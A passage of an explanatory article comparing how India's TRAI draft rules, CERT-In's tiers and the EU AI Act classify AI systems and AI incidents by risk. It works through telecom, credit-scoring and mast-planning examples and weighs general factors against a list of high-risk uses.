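TRAI also proposed a separate scale for incidents, which does have four levels. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* lists them as critical, high, moderate and low, the same names as CERT-In's tiers. Companies would have to record and investigate every AI incident but report only the critical and high ones to TRAI. TRAI has not yet defined the levels or set a deadline for the reports. CERT-In's six-hour reporting deadline does not depend on the system's tier or TRAI's rating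 of the incident.

If TRAI finalises the draft in this form, the telephone company's leak could produce all of these ratings:

| What the company rates | Scale | Likely rating | What the rating affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The missing login check | CVSS | High (7.5) | How soon to fix it |
| The chatbot | CERT-In's tiers | High or critical | How auditors examine it |
| The chatbot | TRAI's draft, systems | Low or medium | How the company manages it under its AI policy |
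| The leak | TRAI's draft, incidents | Probably high or critical | Whether to report it to TRAI |

The chatbot's low or medium rating follows a press article, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026), which suggests that a chatbot for routine customer queries may be in a lower category, while an AI system that manages network traffic could be high-risk because a wrong decision could disrupt mobile services in an area. It isn't clear whether these examples come from TRAI. A company could rate the chatbot higher because of its possible effects on consumers, especially after a leak.

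A system can also rate lower under CERT-In's tiers than under TRAI's draft. Suppose the telephone company has a model that recommends where to build new masts, and the board uses it to plan 20 billion rupees of spending. The model uses only data on how much traffic each area has, and engineers check every recommendation. It could be high-risk under TRAI's draft because of its financial and operational importance. Under CERT-In's factors, it might rate 2 for severity and 1 for everything else, which would make it low by the average and moderate by the worst-factor rule.

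A telecom company could correctly give one system two different classifications. A chatbot, for example, may not be very important for keeping the network running but can leak a lot of personal data. The company should record its reasons for each rating, because "low risk" in one file and "critical" in another will look bad after an incident.

Both ratings depend on mostly the same facts, such as which data the system can reach, who approves its actions and what happens if it stops, so the company could record them once. It could do this during the checks in TRAI's draft, which would require a designated officer to approve every AI system before its first use and the company to reassess the system before modifying it. If the company also required the officer to check CERT-In's tier at those points, it would notice when somebody wanted to connect the chatbot to a new database.

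TRAI could save companies some of this work in the final version. The simplest change would be to rename the incident levels, for example with numbers. TRAI could also accept CERT-In's tier as evidence of a system's security risk and ask companies to rate only what the tier leaves out, mainly the system's importance to the network. Replacing TRAI's three levels with CERT-In's four would be tidier, but the model for planning masts would then probably lose its high rating. TRAI asked for comments by 27 November, and the draft sets no date for a final decision.

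### General factors or a list

TRAI and CERT-In both use general factors, while the EU mainly uses a list. The best argument for factors is that they cover uses nobody thought of when writing the rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. An agent that manages a company's email and cloud accounts still doesn't fit any of the Act's eight areas unless its work includes a listed use, such as sorting job applications. Under CERT-In's factors, it would rate high for autonomy from the start, and probably for data as well.

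Factors also distinguish between systems with the same use. A credit model is less risky at a lender with 200 customers, where staff decide every loan, than at a bank that decides a million loans automatically. The EU's list includes both models. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but not those that profile people, as a credit model does.

The drawback is that two honest assessors may disagree. If they rate the same system on four factors and agree on each factor 80% of the time, independently of the others, they will agree on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). They can still reach the same tier, but near a boundary one different rating is enough to produce different tiers. If one assessor rates the credit model 3, 3, 3 and 2, the average is 2.75 and the tier is high. If the other gives severity and data a 2, the average is 2.25 and the tier is moderate, so the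 requirements that start at the high tier may not apply to the model.

With a list of high-risk uses, a bank can usually find out in a few minutes whether its credit model is high-risk and plan its budget. A regulator can check the answer without learning how the model works. This clarity matters more when the consequences are serious. A court could fine a bank for ignoring a listed use, but it could hardly fine one for rating its data a 2 when another expert would have given it a 3.

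People can still disagree about what a list covers, as with the power agent, which may not count as a safety component. Lists also give companies a reason to describe their products in ways that avoid the listed uses. A vendor might say that its software "prepares loan files" and that the officer assesses the applicant, even if the file comes with a score that officers almost always follow. An assessor using CERT-In's factors would ask how often the officers overrule the score.

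When the European Commission considers adding a use to the EU AI Act's high-risk list, it must consider how autonomously the AI acts, what data it processes, how much harm it could do and how easily people can reverse the outcome. These factors are close to CERT-In's four. The Commission applies them once for everybody, whereas CERT-In asks thousands of organisations to apply its factors separately. The Commission's approach is more consistent but slower, and the Commission can't see how each organisation has set up its system.

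CERT-In could get much of the consistency by publishing a few worked examples for each tier, showing each factor's rating and the reason for it. A hospital with an unusual new agent would still have to work out the agent's tier, but it could compare the agent with the nearest example. Banks wouldn't have to argue from scratch about every credit model.
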